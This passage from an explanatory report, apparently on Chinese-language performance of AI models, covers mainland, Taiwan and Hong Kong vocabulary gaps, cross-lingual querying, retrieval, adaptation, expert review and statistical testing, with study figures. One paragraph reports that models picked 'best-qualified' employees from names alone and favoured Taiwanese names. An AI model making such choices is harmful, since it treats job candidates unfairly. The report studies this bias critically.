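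| Hong Kong | Traditional | Taiwanese or mainland vocabulary, and laws that do not apply there |
| Diaspora | Either | The laws and services of a country where the reader does not live |
| Learners | Often simplified | Idioms, allusions and historical terms without explanation |

There is good evidence on how models handle vocabulary that differs between mainland China and Taiwan. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, tested 11 models on 110 things that have different names in the two places. They gave each model a definition of each thing, in simplified or traditional characters, and asked for the name 15 times. They counted a term as misaligned if a model used the other region's word at least three times.

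An average of 37.5 of the 110 terms were misaligned in traditional characters, compared with 4.4 in simplified characters. Even Taiwan-LLM, a model made for Taiwan, was more accurate in simplified characters. Only Breeze, another model for traditional Chinese, was about equally accurate in both. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, accuracy rose in simplified characters but hardly changed in traditional ones, so the gap grew.

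Converting an answer between simplified and traditional characters does not adapt its vocabulary to the region. A pineapple is *boluo* on the mainland and *fengli* in Taiwan, and *boluo* is still the mainland word when written in traditional characters. Lyu and colleagues counted such cases as misaligned, but their study did not cover Hong Kong, where people also use the word *boluo*, written in traditional characters and pronounced in Cantonese. The same converted answer would be right for Hong Kong but wrong for Taipei, so a deployer cannot choose vocabulary from the characters alone.

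Models do not always favour the mainland. When Lyu and colleagues asked them to pick the best-qualified employee from a list of ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, most picked Taiwanese names more often, partly because they favoured particular characters. The models had no other information, so an unbiased model should have refused to choose.

The hiring test is also relevant to New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law prescribes comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could pass an audit while treating the same person differently depending on which characters are used to write their name.

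### What deployers and developers can change

The remedies differ in who can apply them and in what they cost.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's situation in the prompt | User or deployer | Almost none |
| Ask in several languages and merge | User or deployer | More text to generate and compare |
| Retrieve native sources | Deployer | Search, licences and checking the sources |
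| Adapt the model to a language | Developer | Data and training |
| Have native experts review texts | Deployer | Hours of skilled work |
| Publish scores by language | Developer | Little, once the tests exist |

Describing the user to the model is the easiest option, and MIT Sloan recommends it to companies that want to reach Chinese customers. It has only a small effect on consistency across languages. Resck and colleagues used a form of Fleiss' kappa to measure how well three models' answers to everyday questions agreed across eight languages. Giving the models a nationality raised average agreement from 0.31 to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.41 to 0.42 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma-2-27B. Training them on the answer most languages agreed on raised it more. Giving facts, such as the user's country, purpose and preference for simplified or traditional characters, is probably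 better than telling a model to act Chinese, which invites stereotypes.

**Asking in several languages.** Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Wikidata facts in 13 languages in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*. The question and instructions were always in one language, but the instructions could tell the model to work in another before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers.

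| How the model worked | Question in English | Question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 66.5% | 37.3% |
| Reasoned in the question's language | 72.6% | 53.4% |
| Worked in English | 66.5% | 54.3% |
| 13 attempts in languages it chose, majority answer | 77.7% | 66.6% |
| At least one of those 13 attempts correct | 86.8% | 79.7% |

The thirteen attempts cut the gap between English and Chinese from 29 points to 11. Having the model reason in Chinese before answering gained 16 points, and switching to English gained only one point more. A user who already has a model reason first may therefore gain little by also asking in English.

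The variety of languages helped. Thirteen attempts in Chinese alone, merged with a simpler method, reached only 50.4%. Diskind and colleagues also found an option that takes less computation, in which the model makes one attempt, first considering where a fact came from and then choosing a language. Averaged over all languages, this gained about 16 points over a direct answer. Thirteen such attempts gained about 20 points but took roughly thirteen times as much computation.

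Choosing the right answer is the main difficulty. For 13% of the Chinese questions, at least one attempt was correct but the majority was wrong. Majority voting is especially risky for local history, because the correct detail may appear in only one or two languages. On facts that have a Wikipedia article in just one of the test's languages, a method that could select a minority answer did slightly better than voting, gaining 16.0 points compared with 15.3.

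These were short factual questions, and a majority vote can't settle differences between two essays. An editor could instead list the factual statements in the English and Chinese versions and check any that the other version omits or contradicts. If an event is disputed, the editor shouldn't merge the two accounts, because that would hide the disagreement readers need to see.

Chance also explains part of the difference between answers in two languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that answers in different languages became steadily more alike as the researchers averaged more attempts in each language, up to ten. A deployer should therefore repeat a question in the same language before attributing a difference to the change of language.

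**Retrieving native sources.** Adding documents to the prompt helps more with facts than with writing. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 1.5 Flash search the web when answering questions about ten countries, including China. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose, for example from 60.3% to 74.2% for Ethiopia, but it also became more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype.

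In a second test, nine people from each country rated short stories set there. Stories written with search results scored no better for cultural awareness than those written without (p = 0.83), partly because Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story. All prompts and answers were in English, so the study does not show whether Chinese sources would improve Chinese prose.

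The language of the added text can affect accuracy. Tonga and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B cultural statements in Arabic, and its accuracy on questions about Arab culture rose from 49.3% to 59.6%. Indonesian statements helped less, raising accuracy on Indonesian questions from 58.5% to 60.8%. GPT-4o wrote the statements. The average advantage over other methods was small. For modern Chinese history, a deployer must also choose sources carefully, because an open search may return mostly state media.

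**Adapting a model.** Further training changes which languages a model handles well. Sarvam-m and Magistral are both built on Mistral Small, but in Jain and Chopra's tests, Sarvam-m answered better in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Knowledge is harder to add, as the Llama model with extra Chinese training showed. Few museums or schools could pay for such training, and most would do better to compare existing models on their own texts.

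**Expert review.** Checking translations is cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid native speakers 15 dollars an hour, and each set of test questions took about two hours. Checking history costs more because it takes a specialist, not just a fluent reader, to notice a missing reform or a wrong official title. Specialists also need time to look things up. In the comparison on the imperial examinations, historians who could consult books scored about twice as high as those working from memory. This suggests that a quick read by an expert is a weak safeguard, although answering questions is a different task from reviewing a text.

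A museum with 200 labels can properly review each one in both languages, but the operator of a chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day has to review samples and concentrate on subjects where errors are likely or harmful. The reviewers should come from the places the service is for, since a reader from Beijing may accept words that a reader from Taipei finds foreign.

Publishing scores separately for each language can prevent a bad choice of model, since the best model in English may not be the best in Chinese, as Li, Jiang and Liu found in their rankings. Developers could make these scores more useful by separating simplified from traditional characters and by scoring written texts as well as exam questions.

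A deployer can also run a small test, if it includes enough texts to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose reviewers accept 40 of 50 English texts and 33 of 50 Chinese ones. The gap is 14 points, but the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. With 200 texts in each language and the same acceptance rates, the margin falls to about 9 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Using the same requests in both languages usually narrows the margin further.
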